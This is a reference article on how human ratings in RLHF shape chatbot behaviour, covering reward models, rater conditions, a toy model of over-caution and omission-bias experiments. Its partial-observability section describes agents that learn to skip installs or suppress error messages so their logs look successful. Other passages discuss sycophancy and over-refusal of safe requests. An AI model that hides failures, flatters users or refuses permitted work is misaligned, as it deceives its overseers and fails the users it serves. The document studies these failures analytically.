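# How Human Raters Judge AI Answers: Visible Errors, Unseen Omissions and the Pull towards Caution

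## How human ratings train AI systems, and the errors raters can miss

Companies train AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on human judgements. People score a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two, and developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person who scores or compares answers is a rater, whether a paid contractor, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer, or an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up.

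Developers rely on raters because nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes an answer good. Another reason, Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is true of many answers, but less so when the rater would have to look something up to find the fault, or when the fault is an omission. If raters penalize only the faults they can see, a system that learns from their choices will get better at avoiding criticism but may not become more helpful. It is unclear whether raters do this and whether it has made AI answers needlessly cautious, and there is evidence on both sides.

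### From a choice to a training signal

A user types a prompt, the system writes two answers, and a rater reads both and chooses one. This judgement is called a preference comparison. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers an answer, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early interface at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had eight grades and no tie. Lambert notes that Anthropic, like other developers, reduced each rating to a win or a loss before training on it. Raters who chose A because it was slightly smoother were therefore recorded the same way as raters who chose it because B was dangerous.

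A system produces far too many answers during training for people to rate them all. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. The standard way to connect scores with choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

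P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left side is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B. The reward model gives the two answers the scores r_A and r_B, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 73%. It rises to about 88% for a two-point lead and 95% for three points.

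At the start of training, the reward model's scores are meaningless. For each recorded choice, a program calculates how probable the rater's choice is under the current scores, then adjusts the model slightly to make it more probable. After many thousands of comparisons, the model gives high scores to the answers that raters tend to choose, and it can score answers that no rater has seen.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A flaw that both answers share therefore cancels out. If both leave out the same warning, the same penalty applies to both scores, and the comparison gives no information about the omission. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one.

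The reward model's score is also a prediction of how raters would judge an answer, so it measures truth or usefulness only as far as their judgments do. If raters penalize a blunt tone but miss a wrong dose, the model that best predicts their ratings will give blunt answers lower scores without penalizing the wrong dose.

In the last step, the system answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the system's answers.

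Training does not rely on human choices alone. In mathematics, a program can often check which of two answers is right, and developers also use AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. According to Lambert, people outside the companies do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

### Who rates in 2026

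People still do a great deal of the rating. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which the technology news site 404 Media based on leaked documents and published in September 2026. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI's contractors first write a summary of what the user was trying to accomplish, then score several versions of the reply from one to seven. Writing the summary probably helps them notice omissions, since it is hard to say what an answer lacks before settling what the user needed.

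Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that reviewers judge whether a reply answers the question and avoids flattery, a patronising tone and too many emojis, but do not grade its accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams check the facts, which seems likely but is a guess. One reviewer, paid more than $50 an hour, called the work rote and said the guidelines were changeable and often self-contradictory.

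*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rating projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid them to use AI, and those who review other contractors' work may not even use the grammar checker Grammarly. Contractors told Cox that colleagues use AI anyway and get fired for it, so an unknown share of the "human" ratings comes from machines. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Random choices pull the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula towards one half and shrink the gaps between scores, but they favour neither caution nor boldness. Haste is more worrying, because hurried raters will tend to choose by whatever catches the eye.

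Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, the firm that handles payment for Project Lily, said it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. Its contractors grade AI work against detailed rubrics, and its advertised rates ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Some recruits came from other professions. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who spent months looking for entry-level media work in Canada and became a trainer for xAI's chatbot Grok.

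At the lower end of the pay scale, American data workers earned a median of $15 an hour in a 2025 survey of 160 workers by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers (*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*). Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, puts average pay for data work in Brazil below $2 an hour, though that category covers much more than rating.

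Time limits matter more than pay in determining which errors raters miss. Of the workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 69% had to meet time estimates for their tasks, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for Outlier, a rating platform, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Of all respondents, 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

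The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted dissatisfied workers, and their sample included search raters and others who never compare two chatbot answers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole workforce. But well-qualified raters have made the same complaint. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a communications specialist on a project for a leading AI laboratory, where the client cut the time allowed for each task and raters got no pay for tasks that ran over. Checking a dose against a reliable source takes a minute or two, which a rater with five minutes to read two long answers may not have.

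### Four kinds of error

An error of commission is something wrong or harmful that an answer contains. An error of omission is something useful or necessary that it leaves out. Either kind is visible if a rater can notice it from the answer alone, and hidden if discovering it takes outside knowledge, checking or time.

Take a user who has a heavy cold and asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen, in the United States) an adult may take in a day. A good answer gives the usual limit for a healthy adult, four grams in 24 hours, or eight standard 500-milligram tablets spread over the day. It adds that many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol and count towards the limit. This second fact matters, because someone who takes the full eight tablets and a few hot lemon sachets as well can overdose without knowing it, and an overdose can destroy the liver. Here are four ways for the answer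 to go wrong:

| | Visible in the answer | Hidden without knowledge, checking or time |
|---|---|---|
| **Error of commission** | An offensive sentence: the advice is correct and complete, but the answer adds that only an idiot takes pills without reading the packet. | A subtle false claim: the answer gives the right limit, then adds that cold and flu remedies do not count towards it. |
| **Error of omission** | An open refusal: the answer consists of an apology and a statement that the system cannot advise on medicines. | A missing fact: the answer gives the right limit and never mentions cold and flu remedies. |

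The false claim and the missing fact can lead to the same overdose, but the false claim is easier to catch because a suspicious rater can look it up. The answer with the missing fact reads as complete, and nothing in it points to the omission. The other answer in the comparison may reveal the gap. If that one mentions the hot lemon sachets, even a rater who knows nothing about paracetamol can see that the first one doesn't. If neither mentions them, the omission cancels out of the formula, as described above.

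Whether a fault is hidden also depends on the rater. A pharmacist would spot both faults at once, and a layman with ten minutes and a search engine would spot at least the false claim. Any result about "what raters miss" is therefore specific to the raters, their instructions and the time they had.

The refusal leaves out everything the user asked for, which makes it the largest omission in the table, but no rater could fail to notice it. So the claim that raters overlook omissions does not imply that they like refusals. The same rater could overlook the missing warning and vote firmly against the refusal. Arguments that ratings make AI cautious sometimes conflate the two claims, which need separate evidence. A system can be cautious by declining openly or by leaving things out without saying so, and raters may treat these very differently.

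Several terms for cautious answers are easy to confuse. A refusal openly declines the request. An evasive answer avoids the request without explaining why. For example, a system asked about the dose of paracetamol might recommend rest and fluids and wish the user a quick recovery. Partial compliance is closer to real help. It gives general or safe information but leaves out the risky detail, so the system might explain how paracetamol eases a fever without giving a dose. Evasion and partial compliance are harder to recognise as omissions than a refusal is, and a rater who is skimming may think either one answers the question.

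A hedge is wording that expresses doubt or qualifies a claim, such as advice to ask a pharmacist first. An answer can hedge without omitting anything, and a hedge isn't always a fault. For a user with liver disease, the advice to ask a pharmacist is the most useful line in the answer. Hedging becomes a fault when it expresses too much doubt, or when there are so many qualifications that the user can't find the number they need.

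Over-refusal means refusing requests that the system could have answered safely. It is a mistake in judgement, however the refusal is worded. Declining the paracetamol question is over-refusal, because the same limit is printed on the packet. Refusing to say how much paracetamol would poison a housemate is not over-refusal, and a rater is right to prefer that refusal, because the effects on other people matter as well as the effects on the user.

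The four faults in the table differ a good deal in how much harm they can do. The insult is unpleasant but does the user no physical harm. The refusal leaves the user to check the packet, which is a nuisance, or to guess, which is worse. The two hidden errors could put someone in hospital. The missing-fact answer has a lot of apparent safety, meaning that it looks unlikely to cause harm or blame, but an answer can have apparent safety without serving the user well.

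In Bradley-Terry terms, each fault lowers an answer's score by an amount that depends on how raters reacted to similar faults. The question is then which of the four kinds of error raters punish too much, and which too little, relative to how much those errors actually hurt the user and others.

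## A simple model of how uneven penalties reward caution

How far ratings push a system towards caution depends on how heavily raters penalize each kind of error and how often the system would be wrong if it answered directly. This reference's own simple model combines the two factors using invented numbers, so it can illustrate the direction and rough strength of a bias's effect, but not how biased real raters are.

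### When the direct answer scores better

Suppose a system can answer a question directly or cautiously. A direct answer is right with probability p. It is worth B points to the user if it is right and does H points of harm if it is wrong. A cautious answer leaves out the risky part and is always worth c points. The shortfall, S = B − c, is what the user loses by getting the cautious answer instead of a correct direct one.

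Raters may misjudge both. Suppose a rater notices the shortfall with probability d and otherwise gives the cautious answer full marks. The cautious answer then scores B − dS on average. Suppose the rater also counts the harm of a wrong answer, on average, at k times its true size. The value of k depends on both how often the rater notices errors and how heavily they weigh them, so a rater who catches half of all errors and counts each at double its real harm has k = 1. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by failing to act, would push k above 1.

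Averaged over many questions of the same difficulty, the direct answer scores better when

pB − (1 − p)kH > B − dS

Moving B to the left turns pB − B into −(1 − p)B, and rearranging gives the rule:

1 − p < dS/(B + kH)

The left side is the chance that the direct answer is wrong, and the right side is the largest chance of error at which this rater still favours that answer.

Let B = 10, c = 2 and H = 10, which makes the shortfall 8. For an accurate rater the right side is 8/20, or 0.4, so the direct answer wins whenever it is more than 60% likely to be right. Other raters switch at other points:

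| Rater | d | k | Favours the direct answer when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Counts harm double | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Misses half the shortfall | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Misses half the shortfall and counts harm double | 0.5 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Sees omissions but misses most errors | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 |

At p = 0.7, the direct answer is worth 4 points to the user on average (70% of 10, minus 30% of 10), and the cautious answer is worth 2. A rater who misses half of the cautious answer's shortfall still gives the direct answer 4 points but gives the cautious one 6. Overlooking what the cautious answer lacks is enough to make the rater prefer it, even with no liking for caution or special fear of mistakes. With these numbers, that oversight favors the cautious answer more than counting the harm double does.

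Two biases can also cancel out. A rater who misses half the shortfall and ignores harm (d = 0.5, k = 0) switches at 0.60, exactly where the accurate rater does. Raters can therefore strike a sensible overall balance between caution and directness without judging either one well.

The rater who misses most errors rewards overconfidence. At p = 0.5 the direct answer is worth nothing on average, but this rater gives it 3.5 points, against 2 for the cautious one. The model understates this effect, because it assumes that the rater never gives a wrong answer the value of a right one, which a rater who misses an error will usually do. If the rater notices a share e of errors and gives full marks to wrong answers when the error goes unnoticed, the rule becomes 1 − p < dS/(e(B + H)). With d = 1 and e = 0.3, the right side is 8/6, which is more than 1, so this rater favours the direct answer however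 likely it is to be wrong.

An open refusal is easier to notice than a quiet omission. Suppose a refusal is worth nothing to the user and every rater notices it, so it scores 0. A partial answer worth 2 points, whose shortfall the rater misses half the time, scores 6 on average. The rater therefore puts the partial answer six points above the refusal, although it is only two points better. If raters overlook omissions, their ratings should favour answers that look complete over answers that openly decline. Seeing a fuller answer alongside raises d, but only if the rater can tell that the extra material is true and important.

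Some exam-marking schemes lead to a similar threshold rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a system to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Setting B = 1, c = 0, H = t/(1 − t) and d = k = 1 in the model above gives the same threshold, t. At t = 0.75 a mistake loses three points (*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects a misprinted 2 in the original). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from a store of documents, deducts four points for a mistake, which makes the threshold 0.8.

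If a test gives zero for both a mistake and an "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* finds that the vast majority of popular benchmarks work this way. Developers who tune their systems to such benchmarks therefore push them towards guessing, while human ratings may push them towards caution.

A scoring rule can also serve directly as a training reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses one that, at a threshold of 0.85, gives 0.15 for a correct answer, −0.85 for a mistake and 0 for abstaining. The paper cautions that this incentive doesn't ensure that the system knows its true chance of being right, and the same is true of the simple model in this section. A system that can't tell easy questions from hard ones can't apply a threshold to each question, and may learn to be cautious, or bold, about everything.

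Economists have studied the same problem in human workers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure ones to the easy-to-measure ones. Canice Prendergast's model, in which customers oversee officials by complaining, is even closer to the case of AI raters.

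### How training enlarges a small preference

The threshold determines which style raters favour. How often the trained system uses that style depends on the reinforcement learning step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. Training looks for the behaviour that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting system)

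The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the system's answers have changed. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and because without it the system may give the same high-scoring answer every time. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger it is, the closer the system stays to where it started, even when other answers would score higher.

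The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so they add up to one. If every cautious answer has a higher reward than every direct answer, always by the same gap, this multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by exp(gap/β).

Suppose raters prefer the cautious style in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Suppose also that the system starts out cautious in 20% of its answers, or odds of 0.25. With β = 0.1, the multiplier on these odds is exp(4.05), or about 58. The odds rise to about 14.4, so the share of cautious answers rises from 20% to a little over 93%.

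The result depends heavily on β. The same preference raises the cautious share to only 27% at β = 1 and to 36% at β = 0.5. The result also depends on how strongly raters prefer the cautious style. If they choose it 55% of the time instead of 60%, the share reaches 65% at β = 0.1.

A β of 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may therefore be applying very different amounts of optimization pressure.

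The same arithmetic means that when people disagree, training doesn't reproduce the split in their preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works through the case of two possible answers and concludes that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority preference. If 60% of people like one style and 40% the other, the optimal system with no KL penalty always uses the majority's style, because that earns the highest reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse.

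Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general version of this result and tested it. Their theorem covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks, including caution. Under light training pressure, the feature becomes more common if answers with it receive a higher average reward than answers without it. Under heavy pressure, the result is less predictable because a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

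The researchers tested this on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They took a set of factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a system write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the winner more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap in average score predicts the direction of the change, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for caution.

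Shapira and colleagues also show that counting which style wins more often can mislead. The effect of training depends on the average reward gap, and a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose there are ten comparisons between a cautious and a direct answer. In nine of them, 55% of raters prefer the cautious answer, a gap of 0.20 each time. In the tenth, where the cautious answer is absurd, only 5% prefer it, a gap of −2.94. The average is about −0.11, so training would make the system slightly more direct, even though most raters preferred the cautious answer in nine of the ten comparisons.

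This analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly and training that reaches the optimum. Real training falls short on all three, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, so the 93% is better read as the limit that training is pushed towards than as a forecast.

Raters' biases also have to point the same way to have this effect. Collecting more comparisons doesn't average out a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stress, hypothesizing that distressing working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction and that the shift would pass into the reward model. They have not yet tested this, but the point about averaging applies to haste too. If a five-minute limit makes most raters overlook missing facts, hiring more raters under the same limit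 won't correct this.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In the model so far, raters overlook things they can see or could look up. Raters may also never see what the system did. When an AI agent installs software or searches the web, the person rating it often sees only a log or a final message. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does under these conditions, which they call partial observability.

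In Lang and colleagues' set-up, the system produces a sequence of events, each of which may leave an observable trace. The rater sees the traces, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected values in place of the true ones. If the same events always leave the same traces, and the developer has unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the behaviour with the highest value as judged by the rater. Lang and colleagues call this value J_obs and the true value J.

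One of their examples is about an omission. An agent has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a failed NumPy installation leaves a message, while a successful one leaves nothing. Not trying leaves nothing either. A successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one costs 1. The agent can also switch on full logging, which proves that the installation worked but annoys the user with a long printout and so takes a point off a success. Suppose the installation works half the time. The rater's opinion of a silent log then decides everything:

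| What the agent does about NumPy | True average value | In the eyes of a trusting rater | In the eyes of a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, logging only errors | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries, with full logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting rater assumes a 90% chance that a silent log means success, and the suspicious rater assumes 10%. RLHF on the trusting rater's choices produces an agent that never tries to install NumPy, because trying might leave an error in the log and not trying looks almost exactly like success. With these numbers, RLHF favors not trying whenever the rater puts the chance that silence means success above 30%. Training on the suspicious rater's choices produces an agent that tries to install NumPy but adds unnecessary output to the log to prove it did.

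Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the rater overestimate its behaviour by more than they would overestimate the truly best behaviour, so it looks better. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. Their main theorem is that whenever RLHF selects worse behaviour over the truly best behaviour, the result must show at least one of these failures.

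Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the logic more simply in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A behaviour's evaluation error is how much better it looks than it is. A worse behaviour can win only if its evaluation error exceeds the best behaviour's by at least the true value it gives up. In the NumPy case, not trying gives up 2 points of true value, but it looks 4.5 points better than it is, while the quiet attempt looks 0.25 points worse than it is.

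Partial observability can also reward recklessness. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, and can use a command that suppresses error messages. Success earns 10 points, failure loses 5, and hiding a failure brings a further penalty. If that penalty is 1 point and the chance of success is better than one in three, RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, and few people are that suspicious.

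When the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of working, the agent should stop without installing CUDA. In this example, standard RLHF never teaches the agent to stop if success is possible at all, because the ratings penalize correct caution. A trusting rater rewards the agent for trying and hiding the failures. A very suspicious rater mistakes an honest decision to stop for a concealed failure, so to avoid suspicion the agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail.

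Lang and colleagues prove that working out what raters believe and correcting for it can sometimes solve this problem. However, some differences in value can leave every choice unchanged, and no method can recover these from the choices alone, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs. In the CUDA example, a rater who sees a success message can't tell whether the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings contain no information about how bad it is to suppress them when the installation works. The NumPy example doesn't have this gap. In a test with simulated raters, correcting for their beliefs led to the best behaviour in three cases out of four, and the remaining case was a CUDA one. These are toy problems with a handful of possible events, and the correction requires the rater's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for a real person reading a log.

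The theory fits agents better than it fits ordinary chat. Someone rating an answer about paracetamol sees every word of it but can't see whether the user will later take a cold remedy as well. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes raters who can't see what the system did from raters who mispredict what will happen to the user afterwards. The incentive is similar in both cases, because the rater judges by a guess and the system learns to make that guess more favourable.

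### When a heavy penalty for error is right

A rater who demands near-certainty before preferring a direct answer isn't necessarily biased, because a wrong answer may do a lot of harm. If B stays at 10 and c at 2, but the harm of a wrong answer rises from 10 points to 100, an accurate rater favours the direct answer only when p is above 0.93. At 1,000 points, the threshold is above 0.99.

H depends heavily on whether the user can undo the damage. Getting a library's opening hours wrong might waste someone's trip, while getting a maximum dose wrong may cause irreversible harm. An omission is often easier to repair because the user can ask a follow-up question, but only if they know that something is missing.

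H should also include harm to other people, which the user's own satisfaction does not reflect. A full answer to the question about poisoning a housemate may be accurate, so in such a case 1 − p must be the chance that answering does harm, including the chance that the user intends to poison someone.

Rare disasters are easy to leave out of an estimate. Suppose an error does 1 point of harm in 99 cases and 901 points in the hundredth. The average harm is 10 points, but a person who thinks only of the typical case would estimate 1. To that person, a rater who uses the correct figure would seem to be exaggerating the harm tenfold.

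High stakes don't always favour saying less, because a cautious answer can also do harm. A person with chest pain might ask whether to call an ambulance and get general remarks about healthy living. If a wrong direct answer scores −100 and the vague one scores −50 (c = −50), the shortfall is 60, and the accurate rater's threshold drops from 0.93 to about 0.45. The stakes have raised S as well as H. Raters who treat every medical question as a reason for caution ignore the harm a vague answer can do.

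A developer may have its own reasons to set k above 1. One offensive or dangerous reply can end up in the news or in court, while unhelpful replies usually go unnoticed. The company may therefore benefit from telling raters to penalize embarrassing errors more heavily. But if replies are judged by their effects on users and third parties, the extra weight is a bias that rewards replies for appearing safe.

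In this model, a rater's bias is the distance between the point at which they actually switch to the direct answer and the point at which they would switch with d = 1 and k = 1, counting the losses to everyone affected. A researcher can't measure this bias from preferences alone, because k appears in the formula only multiplied by H, and d only multiplied by S. For example, a rater who exaggerates a 10-point harm tenfold and an accurate rater facing a 100-point harm both switch at 0.93, so their votes look identical. To tell which one is biased, the researcher needs an estimate of the harm that doesn't come from the ratings and a record of how often the direct answers were right.

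An easier check is to tell raters what an answer left out and ask them again. If people prefer an answer about paracetamol dosage that doesn't mention cold remedies, but change their minds when told that those remedies contain paracetamol, they had overlooked the omission. If they don't change their minds, they may have good reasons, or they may weigh harm more heavily when an answer causes it than when it fails to prevent it. To separate those two explanations, researchers need pairs of cases with the same outcome, caused in one case by something the answer said and in the other by something it left out.

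## Psychology experiments on harmful acts and harmful omissions

Psychologists began writing matched pairs of this kind around 1990 to study how people judge other people. In two of their best-known pairs, someone can do harm either by saying the wrong thing or by keeping quiet.

### The tennis player and the witness

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, an amateur tennis player who has reached a club final against the professional Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some endings, John recommends the dressing and Ivan orders it. In others, Ivan chooses it unprompted and John says nothing, knowing that a warning would stop Ivan. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach ache, as John wanted. John's recommendation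 and his silence resemble the two hidden errors in the paracetamol example, the false claim and the missing fact.

In the second story, Ellen sees a car crash and wants to protect the driver who caused it, whom she knows. She either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or tells them nothing.

The students rated how immoral each ending was, from 0 to −100. In the tennis story, 65% rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation in every version, and one student did the reverse. In Ellen's story, 68% rated silence as less bad and nobody did the reverse. Students who drew the distinction rated speaking 28 points worse than silence on average. The researchers paid by the hour, put the endings next to each other and asked for written reasons, so haste doesn't explain this omission bias. Students usually gave causation as their reason. One wrote that in the silent ending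 John doesn't plant the seed, "he just lets it grow". Of the 26 students who blamed John less for his silence and answered the causation questions clearly, 22 said that he had done less to bring about the result.

People may judge the act more harshly because a man who speaks up to cause harm seems more eager to cause it. To test this, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of the 35 people who judged the intentions equal in at least one story, 12 still thought the act was worse, and none thought the omission was. That is about a third, down from two-thirds originally. The researchers had also changed the question and left out the outcome, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original result came from assumptions about intent.

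### Weighing one risk against another

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but kills some children through side effects. The students gave the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Someone who only counts deaths would say 9 in 10,000. Of 53 students, 9% said 9 or 10, 57% said between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no vaccine deaths. Dislike of compulsion can't be the whole explanation, because 47% accepted a rate of 9 when told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway.

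Another group, asked about vaccinating a child of their own, accepted an average of about 5.5 deaths from the vaccine in 10,000. They therefore treated one death from the vaccine as nearly as bad as two from the flu, which is a k of about 1.8 in the simple model above. They accepted 7.1 deaths in 10,000 if the vaccinated children would die because the vaccine had failed to protect them.

But k changed a lot when Ritov and Baron reversed the question. They told 40 people how many children the vaccine would kill and asked how many flu deaths it would take before they vaccinated. For 10 vaccine deaths in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584 flu deaths, or 258 for each vaccine death. For 1,000 vaccine deaths, the ratio fell to about 11. A few huge answers can raise an average like this. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the 1.8 from the vaccine study as the weight that people put on harmful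 acts.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed that this research showed either an effect of omission or a bias. Critics complain that trading off tiny probabilities confuses people, and that researchers would learn more by asking them whether they would vaccinate.

Spranca and colleagues asked people about a medical case in which an infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that stops the infection has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In 13% of comparisons, people rated doing nothing above treatment, even though doing nothing was more dangerous. When the percentages were swapped, people favoured the more dangerous treatment in only 2% of comparisons. Most people preferred the lower risk when they could see both figures, but a rater comparing two AI answers almost never has such figures.

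People don't seem to give helpful acts extra credit to match the extra blame they give harmful ones. In a story about a runaway train, 21 of 32 people thought it worse to switch the train towards three workers than to leave it heading for three. When switching reduced the number at risk from three to two, 10 people ranked it above an omission that left two at risk, and 9 ranked it below. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, likewise found that people always judged acts more harshly than omissions when they led to the worse outcome, but that this gap shrank or reversed when they led to the better one. If raters behaved the same way, they would take extra marks off a direct answer for being wrong but wouldn't reliably add extra marks for being right.

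### How large the effect is

Many classic findings in psychology have failed to replicate, so Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, reran the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online. They registered their plan before collecting data. They also changed the design so that each participant read only one ending of each story and could not compare John's silence with his recommendation.

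The results are reported as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The act seemed more immoral than the omission by d = 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. For responsibility, measured by how much compensation the victim should get, the figures were 0.53 and 0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means that, about 62% of the time, a random person who read about the act would give a harsher judgment than a random person who read about the omission.

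Participants also saw more intent behind the acts (d = 0.28 and 0.58) and a somewhat stronger causal link (0.27 and 0.21). The causation result is hard to interpret because the question was whether John *understood* that his behaviour would affect Ivan, which is closer to foresight than to causation.

Jamison and colleagues' participants expected John and Ellen to feel slightly more regret when they had kept quiet than when they had acted (d = 0.18 and 0.26). Since Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work in 1982, however, psychologists have repeatedly found that people expect more regret after a bad outcome from acting than from doing nothing. For example, people expect an investor who switched shares and lost money to regret it more than one who held on and lost the same amount. Many researchers assumed that omission bias followed the same pattern. Participants may have imagined John regretting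 that he hadn't done more to win, or been unwilling to believe that someone who had actively done wrong would feel remorse. In either case, regret is a poor explanation for why they blamed the acts more.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples. The overall effect was Hedges' g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction, because d is slightly too high in small samples. In the random-pair terms used above, the interval runs from 54% to 71%. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested publication bias, meaning that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published, but the effect remained after most corrections.

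An early version of the analysis, the poster *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, gave g = 0.80 from the same number of samples, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would produce, and a few studies, including Connolly and Reb's, found little effect or an opposite effect. The bias seemed larger when the same person judged both the act and the omission, though this depended on the statistical model. Raters in a preference comparison also see two cases together.

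The 62% shouldn't be used in the previous section's training arithmetic, where a 60% preference had such large effects, because it compares two strangers who each read one story, whereas a win rate counts one person's choice between two answers. Participants were also blaming a human being who wanted to hurt someone, while a rater grading an answer about paracetamol is probably not judging the chatbot's moral character. The experimenters told everyone exactly what John had failed to say, so they measured how heavily people weigh an omission they already know about. They did not test whether a rater would notice one in a text.

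### Whether omission bias is an error

Spranca and colleagues accept that people usually have good reasons to judge omissions more gently. Someone who fails to act may not have known about the danger, and harmful acts tend to take more effort and malice. They think people go wrong when they still judge omissions more gently even though knowledge, intent and outcome are the same, much as a pupil might use the area formula for a parallelogram on a trapezoid. Ritov and Baron also argue from the victims' point of view. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. Some philosophers, such as Frances Kamm, defend the distinction between acts and omissions by appealing to intuitions about particular cases. Ritov and Baron reply that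 the reliability of those intuitions is what is in dispute.

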